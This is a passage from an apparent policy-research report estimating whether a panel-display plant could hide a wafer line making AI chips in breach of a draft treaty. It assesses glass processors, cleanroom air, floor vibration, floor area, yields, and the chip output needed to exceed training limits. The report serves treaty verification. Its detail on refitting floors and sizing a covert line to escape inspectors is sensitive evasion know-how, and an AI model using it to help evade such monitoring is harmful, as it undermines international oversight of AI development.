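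Overlay also rules out the usual way around a resolution limit. The finest lines an immersion scanner can print are 38 nanometres wide with equal spaces, a pitch of 76 nanometres, so it cannot print a 40-nanometre pitch in one exposure. Chipmakers reach that pitch with self-aligned quadruple patterning. They coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film, remove the line so that the film remains as two finer lines, and then repeat the process. As SemiAnalysis noted, both TSMC and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC have made 7-nanometre chips this way without EUV.

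On the FX-6AS, the technique would reduce a 2-micrometre pitch to 0.5 micrometres, which is still more than twelve times too coarse. Further masks would then have to cut the fine lines to length and connect them to other layers, and those masks would be misaligned by up to 230 nanometres. A violator can make 7-nanometre-class chips without EUV but still needs scanners built for wafers. SemiAnalysis thought that even 193-nanometre scanners without immersion could make such chips at higher cost, so a watch list limited to EUV and immersion tools might be too short.

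### Could a display line print AI chips on glass?

The strongest objection is that a violator might not care about density. A panel plant can pattern an enormous area, so if its transistors are thousands of times too large, the violator could make a processor thousands of times larger, accept that it runs slowly, and build many of them, all without bringing wafer tools into the plant.

Sharp's Z80 was an early example of a processor on glass, and engineers have since published figures for later thin-film processors. The best known is PlasticARM, a 32-bit processor on flexible plastic that the chip designer Arm presented in 2021. According to AnandTech's *PlasticArm*, it has 39,157 transistors, equivalent to 18,334 simple logic gates, and runs at 29 kilohertz on 21 milliwatts. All About Circuits puts its area at 59.2 square millimetres. *Bendable non-silicon RISC-V microprocessor* (Ozer, Kufel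 and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor, Flex-RV, which fits 12,596 gates into 17.5 square millimetres and runs at 60 kilohertz.

Neither Flex-RV nor PlasticARM was made on a display line. Flex-RV was made on round 200-millimetre wafers with 0.6-micrometre features, and PlasticARM had 0.8-micrometre features. Both feature sizes are finer than any of Nikon's panel scanners can print.

A better basis for the sum is a copy of the 6502, the eight-bit processor used in the Apple II. *Multi-project wafers for flexible thin-film electronics by independent foundries* (Çeliker, Dehaene and Myny, 2024) describes the chip, which a foundry made in polysilicon on 620 × 750 millimetre sheets of display glass. It has 12,628 transistors, each 3 micrometres long, at a density of 161 per square millimetre. At its top speed of 454.5 kilohertz, it drew 15.3 milliwatts.

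The comparison with Nvidia's H100 rests on these assumptions:

- The H100 has 80 billion transistors, runs at 1.8 gigahertz and draws 700 watts.
- The glass version has the same number of transistors and does the same work in each clock cycle.
- The density of a small test chip holds at any size, with no extra room for long wires, power lines or spare parts.
- Many slow processors can share a task with no loss.

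The last two make the glass look better than it is. The circuit would cover 80 billion / 161 = 497 million square millimetres, or 497 square metres, which is a square 22 metres on a side. That is about 180 Gen 6 sheets, or 83 of the Gen 8.6 sheets that BOE uses for OLED. The circuit would run 1.8 gigahertz / 454.5 kilohertz ≈ 4,000 times slower than the H100.

To match one H100, the plant would therefore have to make about 4,000 of these circuits, together covering 2 square kilometres. TCL's Gen 8.5 line in Guangzhou would need two months to process that much glass, assuming it could make polysilicon at all.

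The most favourable published case is FLEXI, a thin-film chip from Tsinghua University for wearable medical devices. CGTN (2026) reported that its smallest version has 10,628 transistors in 31.12 square millimetres. The People's Government of Hunan Province gives a top speed of 12.5 megahertz at 2.52 milliwatts. If that speed and power are for the smallest version, the same calculation gives a much better result, though still a poor one.

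| Processor | Clock rate | Area of an H100-sized circuit (m²) | Times slower than an H100 | Area to match one H100 (m²) | Power to match one H100 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlasticARM | 29 kHz | 65 | 62,000 | 4,000,000 | 1,400 |
| Flex-RV | 60 kHz | 28 | 30,000 | 830,000 | 280 |
| 6502 on display glass | 454.5 kHz | 497 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 380 |
| FLEXI | 12.5 MHz | 234 | 144 | 34,000 | 2.7 |

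PlasticARM and Flex-RV use resistors in place of some transistors, so their rows compare logic gates and count four of the H100's transistors as one gate.

If a plant shrank the 6502's transistors to 1 micrometre, the smallest size Nikon's best panel tool can print, nine times as many would fit in the same area. Each might also switch about nine times faster, because the time a charge takes to cross a transistor is roughly proportional to the square of the distance. The glass needed to match one H100 would then drop from 2 million square metres to about 24,000, close to the figure for FLEXI. This may be optimistic, because Çeliker and colleagues warn that polysilicon transistors become less uniform as they shrink towards a micrometre and below.

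### Yield and power

Çeliker and colleagues found that 89 per cent of the 100 processors they measured on display glass worked. If faults occur at random, that implies about one fatal fault per 108,000 transistors, or some 740,000 in an H100-sized circuit. The plant would have to work around these faults by dividing the circuit into small blocks, testing each one and connecting only those that work. The blocks would need to be well under a million transistors, because only about one in 10,000 blocks of that size would work.

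But a mature display line must have a far lower fault rate than that, because a 4K television made at that rate would have about 230 dead subpixels and be unsellable. If the rate were one fault in 25 million transistors, or about one dead subpixel per television, 96 per cent of million-transistor blocks would work, and spare blocks could replace the rest. Uneven speed would also limit performance. All 85 of the working processors that Çeliker and colleagues tested for speed ran at 357 kilohertz, but only 23 of them reached 454.5 kilohertz.

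Ozer and colleagues put only a few dozen bytes of memory on their chip, because more than about a kilobyte would have taken too much area and power. A glass processor would have to rely on ordinary memory chips, but the plant could buy these, so memory is not decisive either.

Power is a much harder problem to solve. One H100-sized circuit built like the 6502 would draw 97 kilowatts, and the 4,000 needed to match a real H100 would draw 380 megawatts, more than 500,000 times the H100's 700 watts. Lowering the voltage would help, because the energy used per switching operation falls with the square of the voltage. Going from 9 volts to 2, the lowest at which the 6502 worked, would cut that energy by a factor of about 20, but the processors would run more slowly and the plant would have to make even more of them. PlasticARM and Flex-RV do not solve the problem, because 99 per cent of their power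 leaks away whether or not they are computing.

Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. By extrapolation from FLEXI's figures, matching that cluster's computing power would take 169 square kilometres of glass. The Guangzhou line would need 14 years to make that much, and the glass would draw nearly 14 gigawatts. H100s with the same computing power would need about 5 megawatts, including cooling.

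The weakest point in the calculation is its assumption that a violator would copy the H100 transistor by transistor. AI models can work with low-precision numbers, and FLEXI saves energy by computing inside its memory, so a purpose-built design might do several times better than these figures, perhaps much more. If it did a hundred times better, the glass for the 5,000-chip cluster would take about two months to make, which is no longer absurd, but running the cluster would still take 137 megawatts, about 27 times as much as the real chips. The sheets would cover 1.7 square kilometres if laid flat, and even stacked in racks they would be far harder to hide than the data centre they were meant to replace. A wafer line could make all 5,000 chips from fewer than 200 wafers even if half the chips failed, because about 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on one wafer.

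## Clean air, vibration and floor strength

A panel plant cannot usefully print AI chips on its own glass, so anyone making them there would have to bring in wafer tools. Those tools need a building that keeps dust and harmful gases off the wafers, holds the scanners almost still and bears their weight. An owner can improve the air in an existing hall fairly easily, but the floor is much harder to improve because its stiffness depends on beam depth and column spacing.

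### Cleanroom classes

The standard ISO 14644-1 grades cleanrooms from ISO 1, the cleanest, to ISO 9, which is about as dusty as ordinary room air. The class number is a power of ten. A room of class N may hold up to 10^N particles of 0.1 micrometres or larger in each cubic metre of air. The limit for other sizes follows from a formula:

C = 10^N × (0.1 / D)^2.08

C is the number of particles allowed per cubic metre, and D is the particle size in micrometres. In *ISO 14644-1:2015(E)*, each limit applies to the total number of particles of the stated size and larger.

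An older American standard rated cleanrooms by the number of particles of 0.5 micrometres or larger in a cubic foot of air. A "class 100" room could have up to 100, or about 3,500 per cubic metre, which corresponds to ISO 5. The standard lapsed in 2001, but engineers still use its class names. The limits below come from Beckman Coulter's *ISO 14644 cleanroom recovery testing explained*.

| ISO class | Older name | Particles ≥ 0.1 µm per m³ | Particles ≥ 0.5 µm per m³ | Particles ≥ 1 µm per m³ |
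|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Class 1 | 1,000 | 35 | No limit set |
| 4 | Class 10 | 10,000 | 352 | 83 |
| 5 | Class 100 | 100,000 | 3,520 | 832 |
| 6 | Class 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 35,200 | 8,320 |
| 7 | Class 10,000 | No limit set | 352,000 | 83,200 |

Panel makers publish little about the cleanroom classes they use. As a rough guide, array halls run at about ISO 5, with cleaner air around the scanners and coaters. Cell assembly needs about ISO 6 and module assembly about ISO 7. Engineering ToolBox lists the old classes 1 and 10 (ISO 3 and 4) for chip production, so an array hall would be one or two classes less clean than chip production needs.

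Those figures suit older chip plants, where wafers travelled in open cassettes and the whole room had to be as clean as the wafers required. Fabs for 300 mm wafers use sealed pods. A vehicle sets a pod down on a tool's loading port, the pod's door opens into a small enclosure called a mini-environment, and a robot inside takes out the wafers. The mini-environment has its own fans and filters, which keep its air at about ISO 1 to 3. Room air never reaches the wafers, so the room can be ISO 5 or 6.

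Modern wafer tools supply most of their own clean air, and an array hall is probably clean enough for them. A module hall would need many more filters and a stronger air supply.

### Small particles and harmful gases

As a common rule of thumb, a particle can ruin a line if it is at least about half as wide as the line. A television panel has 3-micrometre lines, so particles of 1.5 micrometres or more can damage it. The finest wires in a 7-nanometre-class chip are about 20 nanometres wide, so a 10-nanometre particle can break a wire or bridge two wires. By the ISO formula, a cubic metre of ISO 5 air may hold about 360 particles large enough to harm the panel. If the formula held down to 10 nanometres, the same air could hold 12 million particles large enough to harm the chip.

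The second figure is too high in practice, because cleanroom filters catch very small particles well and the ISO classes do not cover sizes below 0.1 micrometres. It still shows why a room's ISO class is a poor guide to its fitness for fine chips. Panels also tolerate damage better than chips do. A single dead subpixel may go unnoticed, and the plant can repair some faults with lasers.

Molecular contamination is a separate problem, because particle filters let gases through. Three kinds matter most for a converted display plant:

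- **Ammonia and similar bases.** The resists for 193-nanometre and EUV light work by releasing a little acid, which sets off many further reactions when the wafer is baked. Around one part per billion of ammonia can neutralise enough acid to distort the pattern. The resists for the 365-nanometre light of panel scanners usually do without this amplification, so they are much less sensitive.
- **Organic vapours.** Deep-ultraviolet light breaks them down and leaves a film on the scanner's lenses.
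- **Boron.** Ordinary glass-fibre filters can release traces of it, especially where there are acid fumes. It does no harm on glass but acts as a dopant in silicon.

A working panel line would make the first problem worse, because it uses ammonia to deposit silicon nitride and many of the liquids that strip its resist contain related compounds. A wafer line next door would need its own air circulation, chemical filters and boron-free filters. These are all ordinary products that an owner can install without altering the structure. Some panel makers also use chemical filters, so an inspector would learn little from finding them.

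### How still the floor has to be

During an exposure, the mask and the wafer move in step. If the floor shakes them out of step, the image blurs or lands in the wrong place. Inspection microscopes are also sensitive to vibration. Brownjohn's *Vibration control of sensitive manufacturing facilities* describes a memory-chip maker whose electron microscopes seemed faulty because their images wandered by a micrometre or two, about the width of the tracks they were checking. The cause was the building's sway, but the supplier had worded its limits on floor vibration so poorly that the chipmaker could argue that its building met them.

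To avoid such disputes, engineers use standard limits called the VC (vibration criterion) curves, which run from VC-A to the stricter VC-E. Engineers measure the floor's velocity, split the signal into narrow frequency bands and take an average (the root mean square) in each. The floor meets a curve if no band's average exceeds the curve's limit. *Assessment of vibrations induced in factories by automated guided vehicles* (Lee, Wang and Su, 2013) gives the limits as constant from 8 to 100 hertz and looser below 8 hertz, where few tools resonate.

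| Curve | Velocity limit (µm/s) | Floor movement at 10 Hz (nm) | Finest detail it suits (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-A | 50 | 800 | 8 |
| VC-B | 25 | 400 | 3 |
| VC-C | 12.5 | 200 | 1 |
| VC-D | 6.25 | 100 | 0.3 |
| VC-E | 3.1 | 50 | 0.1 |

The third column is the velocity divided by 2π × 10 hertz.

Display plants fall in the middle of this scale. Lee and colleagues state that VC-B or VC-C is normally enough for the sensitive tools in an LCD plant, and *Generic Vibration Criteria*, a guide from the Korean isolation equipment maker Daeil Systems, lists panel scanners under VC-C. Chip fabs aim for VC-D or VC-E, according to Newport's *Environmental Vibration Criteria*, so their floors can vibrate only one-half to one-eighth as much. Even VC-E is suitable only for details down to 0.1 micrometres. For finer work, scanner makers rely on isolation inside the machine and set their own floor limits,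 which they rarely publish.

### What engineers have measured

Display fab floors do not always meet even their own vibration targets. Lee and colleagues studied an LCD factory where automated vehicles of about 2.2 tonnes carried glass between tools. They checked a computer model of the floor against measurements, then used it to test different traffic patterns. One vehicle moving at 2 metres a second shook the floor at up to 3.1 times the VC-B limit, or about 79 micrometres a second. Three vehicles in close convoy reached 9.6 times the limit. Slower vehicles caused less vibration. Lee and colleagues report that most LCD factories have this vibration problem when they start up.

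*An analysis and assessment of transient vibration phenomenon for precision equipment* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2007) describes a coating machine in a Korean LCD plant that was leaving stains about 5 millimetres apart on the glass. The machine's nozzle moved at 150 millimetres a second, so the spacing suggested a vibration of about 30 hertz. The researchers traced it by measurement to a nearby robot that loaded the glass and shook the floor at 26 hertz. The base under the coater vibrated at very roughly 29 micrometres a second, between VC-A and VC-B, and the vibration grew 17-fold between there and the nozzle. When the robot carried glass at 80 per cent of full speed, the vibration at the nozzle fell by almost three quarters.

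The coater's base had met the manufacturer's vibration limit throughout, but that did not guarantee good panels. The limit was 500 micrometres a second at the higher frequencies, ten times looser than VC-A. An owner who put a wafer scanner on such a floor could not rely on a specification sheet either, and would have to measure the floor's vibration while the display line was running.

Not every bay in a chip plant meets VC-E. Daeil Systems measured the floor of a wafer-tester bay on a chip line in Giheung, South Korea, and found that it met only VC-B in the vertical direction. Wafer testers tolerate more movement than scanners do. A hidden line would need very still floors mainly under its scanners and finest inspection tools, which is a small part of its floor area. Published measurements from the scanner bays of advanced logic fabs are hard to find, so the exact difference in vibration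 between those bays and a display fab's floor is uncertain.

### Slabs, columns and spans

The usual fab floor is a waffle slab, a concrete plate with a grid of deep ribs underneath. The ribs make it very stiff for its weight, and holes between them let the cleanroom's air flow down to the level below. Thick, closely spaced columns hold it up. Brownjohn describes ribs more than a metre deep and a proposed fab with columns a metre square, spaced 8 to 9 metres apart.

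Stiffness and weight both reduce floor vibration. A stiff floor has a high natural frequency, the rate at which it vibrates most readily, so footsteps and traffic are less likely to make it resonate. A heavy floor moves less when something strikes it. Deeper beams add both stiffness and weight, but they help only up to a point, because the columns and cross-beams then start to flex.

Some display plants have similar floors. *A Dynamic Structure Design of PC type Sub-structure* (2004), a Korean conference paper, tested one type of precast grid beam for both chip and LCD plants. Lee and colleagues describe two common designs. One is a waffle slab on a grid of beams 1.2 metres deep. The other is a flat slab with air holes, known as a cheese slab, on giant steel trusses. The trusses allow one cleanroom to sit above another with few columns in the way.

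The factory they modelled was of the second type, with spans of 36 metres. Its floor had a natural frequency of 6.1 hertz, while the lowest frequencies in Brownjohn's fab were about 20 hertz. Trucks on nearby roads produce strong vibrations up to about 14 hertz, so the display floor's natural frequency falls in the range that fab floors are designed to avoid. Two panel plants of the same size and cleanliness may therefore differ greatly in their value as cover, and an inspectorate would miss this difference if it ranked sites by floor area alone.

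Drawings would help to tell the two kinds of fab apart, but only roughly. Brownjohn estimated how much one person walking would shake a proposed fab floor and got about 8, 12 or 17 micrometres a second, depending on the method. The lower two figures meet the VC-C vibration limit, but the highest meets only the looser VC-B. He also found that finished floors usually vibrate less from footsteps than calculated. Measuring the floor with vibration sensors for a few hours would be more informative than studying drawings.

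### What an owner can add later

One option is to install dampers under the floor, which turn its movement into heat. In the model by Lee and colleagues, six dampers along a line of three spans cut the vibration from one vehicle by 77 per cent at the centre of the floor, enough to meet VC-B. Meeting VC-D would have required a cut of 92 per cent, and VC-E 96 per cent. Shorter spans did not reliably help, because the stiffer floor could resonate with other frequencies that the vehicles produce.

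The owner could instead stop the vehicles, which would remove that source of vibration. But vehicles carrying glass are part of the display business that makes the cover believable. The closer the panel line is to the scanners, the harder it is to keep both running well. Gaps in the structure can separate two parts of a building, though Brownjohn warns that they may have little effect on vibration below 10 hertz.

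Another option is to treat only the spots where sensitive tools stand. There are two kinds of base:

- **A stiff pedestal.** The coater that Baek and colleagues studied stood on a block of steel and concrete, 355 millimetres thick and weighing 7.4 tonnes, which builders had joined to the floor's main beams. Such a block is about as stiff as the beams and also about as still, so it cannot make a poor floor good. Fitting the extra beams underneath is awkward, casting concrete on the spot makes dust, and the finished block is hard to move.
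- **A floating base.** Acentech, an acoustics consultancy, describes a heavy concrete block on very soft springs, usually air springs. Sensors and motors can be added to push against any movement that remains.

Floating bases can greatly reduce vibration. In a display maker's research building, also in Giheung, Daeil Systems measured a floor that met only VC-A vertically, while the top of an isolation platform met VC-E in every direction. The platform carried an electron microscope, which is far lighter than a scanner. On the chip line, a similar platform improved the vertical reading from VC-B to VC-E but worsened one horizontal direction from VC-D to VC-C. Those readings were taken before the tool was in place and the final tuning done. Both results come from Daeil Systems, which sells the platforms.

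A scanner is harder to float on a soft base than a microscope because its stages speed up and stop several times a second, creating large forces that would rock the base. It needs a base that is both still and stiff, which depends on the building's floor. A good waffle floor with new pedestals might well be enough for immersion scanners. A 36-metre truss floor would probably need new columns or a separate structure standing on the ground.

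Panel makers install pedestals and dampers too, so neither would look strange in a display plant. A bay built to the VC-E vibration standard would be harder to explain, because no panel scanner needs a floor that stable.

### Weight, height and the level below

Panel scanners are enormous, so their halls suit wafer scanners better than might be expected. Canon's Gen 8 machines measure 10.5 × 12.1 metres and stand 6 metres tall, and one of its Gen 6 models is 6.4 metres tall. Nikon's *Manufacturing on a giant scale with extreme precision* compares its Gen 10.5 scanner to a tennis court in size and a large aircraft in weight. About 50 trailers bring the parts, including one that weighs 12 tonnes, and engineers assemble the machine inside the plant. A hall that has received such a machine has a tall ceiling and a delivery route for very heavy parts.

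Nikon's comparison gives no exact weight, but an empty long-haul airliner weighs very roughly 130 to 220 tonnes. Spread over the 260 square metres of a tennis court, that is 0.5 to 0.8 tonnes per square metre. Smaller display tools can put more weight on each square metre of floor. The coater that Baek and colleagues studied weighed 33 tonnes and measured 3.1 × 5.1 metres, which works out to 2.1 tonnes per square metre.

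The clearest published weight for a wafer scanner is for ASML's newest EUV type, the EXE:5200B, which Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts at 150 tonnes. That weight would have to be spread over 71 square metres to put no more load on each square metre of floor than the coater does. On the truss floor that Lee and colleagues modelled, one bay of slab weighs about 330 tonnes, so a single scanner would add nearly half that weight. Whether the trusses could carry it depends on their design margin, which is unpublished.

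Height may also be an obstacle for this type. TweakTown's *ASML ships industry's first High-NA EUV lithography scanner to Intel* reported that the earlier EXE:5000 is three storeys tall and that Intel had to build a taller extension for it. TweakTown is not a strong source on construction, and the three storeys may include equipment on the floor below.

A violator is more likely to use immersion scanners, which are much smaller and can make 7-nanometre-class chips. Reliable published weights are hard to find for both immersion scanners and standard EUV scanners. Panel plants already hold larger machines, so weight and height are unlikely to rule out immersion scanners, though the beams beneath each scanner would need checking.

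Cranes matter more for EUV. Chipmakers usually hang permanent cranes above EUV scanners to lift out heavy parts for servicing, and the roof or ceiling frame has to carry the load. Panel plants have lifting gear for their own scanners, but owners do not normally publish its capacity, the floor's rated load or the hall's clear height.

Both kinds of plant have a service level under the cleanroom for pumps, pipes and returning air. Vacuum pumps on this level shook the coater at 83 hertz in the plant that Baek and colleagues studied. A wafer line has more tools per square metre and needs more pumps, gas lines and drains, which could crowd this level. An EUV scanner also needs room there for the large laser that drives its light source. Tata Consulting Engineers' *Why Vibration Isolation Matters in Semiconductor Fabs and OSAT Facilities* advises fabs to separate this machinery from the cleanroom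 above, which is easier in a new building than in one already full of pipes.

The shell is therefore a moderate obstacle to a line without EUV if the plant has a short-span waffle floor, and a serious one if it has long trusses. A line with EUV would probably require structural work in either type of plant. The table applies this assessment to the array hall of a large panel plant.

| Status | Requirement | Basis | Missing figures |
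|---|---|---|---|
| Already met | Particles in the room's air | Sealed pods allow ISO 5 or 6 | Classes in working panel plants |
| Already met | Vibration for most tools other than scanners and fine inspection | VC-B or VC-C is probably enough | Limits for individual wafer tools |
| Already met | Height and delivery route for immersion scanners | Panel scanners are about 6 m tall and arrive in heavy sections | Clear height of halls |
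| Met after refit | Clean air around the wafer | Mini-environments come with the tools | None that matters |
| Met after refit | Molecular contamination | Chemical filters and separate air circulation | Gas levels in panel plants |
| Met after refit | Vibration at immersion scanners, short-span waffle floor | Pedestals and isolation | Measurements from scanner bays |
| Met after refit | Floor load for immersion scanners | Beam checks and new bases | Scanner weights, floor ratings |
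| Met after refit | Service level for a line without EUV | More pumps, pipes and drains | Height and free space |
| Needs structural work | Vibration at any wafer scanner, long-span truss floor | Natural frequency of about 6 Hz in the one plant studied | Data from other plants |
| Needs structural work | Floor load and cranes for EUV | 150 t for the newest type | Weights of standard EUV scanners, crane capacities |
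| Needs structural work | Height for the newest EUV type | Intel built a taller extension | Exact height needed |

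## Floor area and the size of a hidden wafer line

A panel plant with suitable air and floors would still be a poor cover site if a wafer line took up so much room that the display business could not continue. That depends on how much cleanroom space a wafer line needs and how small a line can be while still making enough chips to matter.

### Site, floor and cleanroom

Companies give the size of a plant as site area, total floor area or cleanroom area. Site area is the land inside the fence. Total floor area includes every storey of every building, including offices, storage and water treatment. Cleanroom area covers only the part where production takes place.

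The largest panel plants are Gen 10.5, and the clearest figures are for TCL CSOT's t6 plant in Shenzhen. CEEDI (2021), an engineering company whose subsidiary designed the plant, gives a total floor area of 900,000 square metres, and TCL (2018) gives a capacity of 90,000 sheets a month. Panel makers rarely publish cleanroom areas, and even floor areas are hard to find for Gen 8.5 plants.

The closest substitutes for floor-area figures are figures for land area. TechNode's *Display panel maker BOE launches $8.72 billion production line construction* (2024) gives 1,400 acres for BOE's Gen 8.6 plant in Chengdu. "Acres" is almost certainly a mistranslation of the Chinese mu, a fifteenth of a hectare, which would make the site about 93 hectares. SMM's *BOE's 6th-Generation New-Type Semiconductor Display Line Achieves Full-Scale Mass Production in Beijing* (2025) gives 42 hectares for a Gen 6 plant,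 which is probably also land area.

TSMC publishes more about its chip plants. TSMC (2010) gave all three measures for Fab 15 in Taichung, which it planned for 28-nanometre-class chips, and TSMC (2018) did the same for the first three phases of Fab 18 in Tainan, which makes 5-nanometre chips. DIGITIMES gave the site and cleanroom areas for the Japanese plant of TSMC's subsidiary JASM. AleksandarK, in *TSMC to Open Kumamoto Fab 1 on February 24*, put that plant's initial capacity at 40,000 wafers a month.

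| Plant | Makes | Site (ha) | Total floor (m²) | Cleanroom (m²) | Monthly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL CSOT t6, Shenzhen | Gen 10.5 panels | – | 900,000 | – | 90,000 sheets |
| BOE, Chengdu | Gen 8.6 OLED panels | 93 | – | – | 32,000 sheets |
| BOE, Beijing | Gen 6 LCD panels | 42 | – | – | 50,000 sheets |
| TSMC Fab 18, phases 1–3 | 5 nm logic | 42 | 950,000 | Over 160,000 | Over 83,000 wafers |
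| TSMC Fab 15 | 28 nm logic | 18.4 | 430,000 | 104,000 | Over 100,000 wafers |
| JASM, Kumamoto | 12–40 nm logic | 21.3 | – | 45,000 | 40,000 wafers |

A plant's site area, as outlined on a satellite image, is a poor guide to the size of its cleanroom. According to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024), TSMC is copying Fab 18 as closely as it can for its three fabs near Phoenix. Yet the Arizona site covers 457 hectares, eleven times the land that Fab 18's first three phases occupy.

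The t6 plant and the first three phases of Fab 18 have almost the same total floor area. Cleanroom takes up only about 17 per cent of Fab 18's floor area and about 24 per cent of Fab 15's. Much of the rest supports production. NIST's list of buildings for Arizona includes a warehouse, a central utility plant, a water treatment centre and separate stores for chemicals and speciality gases. A panel plant already has buildings of this kind, though a wafer line would need some chemicals that a panel line does not.

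### How much cleanroom a wafer needs

The usual measure of a chip plant's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of new wafers the line begins each month. Dividing the cleanroom area by this number gives the area per monthly wafer start, a rough guide for sizing a line.

For Fab 15, the result is 104,000 / 100,000 = 1.0 square metre per monthly wafer. This is an upper limit, because TSMC described the capacity only as more than 100,000. TSMC (2011) later gave a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month for the third of the plant's four phases. If the other phases have the same capacity, the figure drops to 0.65. The figure for JASM's plant is 1.1.

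Fab 18 needs about twice as much. TSMC expected the first three phases to make more than a million wafers a year, or 83,000 a month, which gives 160,000 / 83,000 = 1.9 square metres per monthly wafer. The Arizona fabs provide a second estimate. TSMC (2022) puts the cleanroom of each Fab 18 phase at 58,000 square metres, and AnandTech's *TSMC to Receive $6.6B Under US CHIPS Act* estimates that each Arizona fab will start around 25,000 wafers a month. If the Arizona cleanrooms are the same size as the ones they copy, they need 2.3 square metres per monthly wafer.

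Chips with finer features need more cleanroom space because each wafer goes through more steps. A 7-nanometre-class chip made without EUV takes nearly twice as many photomasks as a 28-nanometre chip. The most likely hidden line would therefore need about 2 square metres of cleanroom per wafer, as Fab 18 does.

At that rate, a line starting 10,000 wafers a month needs 20,000 square metres, close to the size of an ordinary chip plant. TSMC said a Fab 18 phase, at 58,000 square metres, was about double the size of a standard logic fab, which implies about 29,000 for the standard one. Its plan for Fab 22, as SemiWiki republished it, implies 28,000, and TSMC (2012) implied 22,000 for a typical plant of that time.

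### Why small lines are less efficient

A line starting 1,000 wafers a month would need more than the 2,000 square metres that the same rule gives, because it needs at least one of every type of tool, even those it uses little.

Scanners are the tools least affected by a line's small scale. ASML's NXT:1980Fi exposes up to 330 wafers an hour, so it can make about 143,000 exposures in a 30-day month if it runs 60 per cent of the time. A 7-nanometre-class wafer needs about 80 exposures, one for each mask. A line making 1,000 wafers a month therefore needs 80,000 exposures, and one scanner has more than enough capacity even if it prints every layer. A line ten times larger needs six scanners, so the small line has 1.7 times as many scanners per wafer.

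The waste is worse for a tool that each wafer visits only once. Suppose a machine deposits one film at 20 wafers an hour and runs for 60 per cent of the month. It can process 8,640 wafers a month, so the small line uses an eighth of its capacity, and the larger line needs two machines. The small line then uses five times as much floor per wafer for this type of tool.

Contamination rules increase the minimum further, since tools that handle copper cannot also handle bare transistors. When a machine breaks down, a large fab can send wafers to another of the same type, but a line with only one of that type stops until engineers repair it. An operator who wanted steady output would duplicate the least reliable tools.

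A floor-area penalty of two to three times seems reasonable as an average over a whole line, so the small line would need a cleanroom of 4,000 to 6,000 square metres. Research centres such as imec in Belgium run 300 mm pilot lines in cleanrooms of several thousand square metres, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. For the larger line, 20,000 to 25,000 square metres allows for some waste.

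Cutting the line to 100 wafers a month would save little additional floor space, because the line would already have only one machine of most types. A violator might still choose so small a line to reduce power and chemical use.

### From wafers to working chips

The main chip of an H100 measures 814 square millimetres. Before it is cut out and packaged, such a chip is called a die. The standard estimate of how many whole dies fit on a round wafer is:

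N = π × d² / (4 × S) − π × d / √(2 × S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, which gives 86.8. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, which come to 23.4, leaving 63 whole dies per wafer. A line that starts 1,000 wafers a month therefore makes 756,000 dies a year, and one that starts 10,000 makes 7.56 million.

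Many of those dies will not work. The yield is the share that do, which depends heavily on die size. If faults fall at random, the yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal faults per square centimetre. Mature advanced processes reach a D of about 0.1, which gives a yield of 44 per cent for a die of 8.14 square centimetres.

A new line would do worse. At one fault per square centimetre, only about 3 dies in 10,000 would work, and the smaller line would make about 220 working dies a year. This is a serious objection to estimates based on floor area, because a line can fit in the available space and still produce almost no working dies.

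The violator can reduce the number of chips lost to faults in two ways. Designers can include spare blocks and switch off the faulty ones, as Nvidia does by selling H100s with 132 of their 144 main processing blocks active. They can also make the dies smaller. By the same two formulas, a wafer holds 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, and at one fault per square centimetre about 235 of them would work, with the same total area as 29 H100 dies. The violator would then have to connect many small chips, and data moves more slowly between chips than within one. For a line that works at all, it seems fair to assume that 10 to 60 per cent of large dies would be usable, with the lower end more likely in its first years.

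### The cost of an older process

A violator without EUV machines would also make weaker chips. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC makes on a 7-nanometre process, has a slightly larger die than the H100 but performs only 312 trillion, or 0.32 H100-equivalents. The V100, made on a 12-nanometre process, has a die nearly the same size as the H100's and performs 125 trillion, or 0.13 H100-equivalents.

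These ratios probably overstate the effect of the process, because Nvidia also improved its designs between generations and a violator could apply newer design ideas to an older process. For a first estimate, though, the A100 is a good stand-in for what a hidden 7-nanometre-class line could make, because companies have used it to train large models.

| Yield | Faults per cm² | Good dies a year, 1,000 starts a month | H100-equivalents | Good dies a year, 10,000 starts a month | H100-equivalents |
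|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 76,000 | 24,000 | 760,000 | 240,000 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 227,000 | 72,000 | 2.3 million | 720,000 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 454,000 | 143,000 | 4.5 million | 1.4 million |

The table describes a line running at full rate all year. A new line would spend months or years below that rate while its engineers found and fixed problems.

### How many chips would matter

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit by accident.

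At a yield of 10 per cent, each wafer would give about six working chips, or 2 H100-equivalents. Eight wafers would reach the limit on computing power, and the smaller line would start that many in six hours. Each cluster is also limited to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen A100-class chips with 80 gigabytes each would reach the memory limit with a third of the permitted computing power, and three wafers would supply them.

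However, the 16-chip limit is deliberately low, and exceeding it would not by itself make a dangerous AI system. The draft's ban on large training runs is a better guide to what would. It caps training runs at 10²⁴ operations, which Scher and colleagues calculate would take 16 H100s two years. If the work divided perfectly, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need little more than a day. Older chips that lack the H100's faster 8-bit arithmetic might need two or three days. Even in the low-yield case, the smaller line would make that many chips in five months of full production.

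The output of a hidden line can also be compared with the number of chips that would escape the agreement anyway. One of the draft's co-authors, writing for MIRI, guessed that this would be 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. At a yield of 30 per cent, the smaller line would make 10,000 in under two months and 500,000 in seven years. The larger line would make 500,000 in a little over eight months.

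But the guess is about chips that already exist, such as those a state hid before the agreement or gaming processors modified for AI. The co-author expected monitoring to catch effectively all new chips, and the hidden stock to shrink as chips wore out. A secret line would make new chips undetected and replace the ones that wore out. If chips lasted four years, the smaller line at a yield of 30 per cent could maintain a stock of about 290,000 H100-equivalents indefinitely. A stock of that size is well within the range MIRI was prepared to consider.

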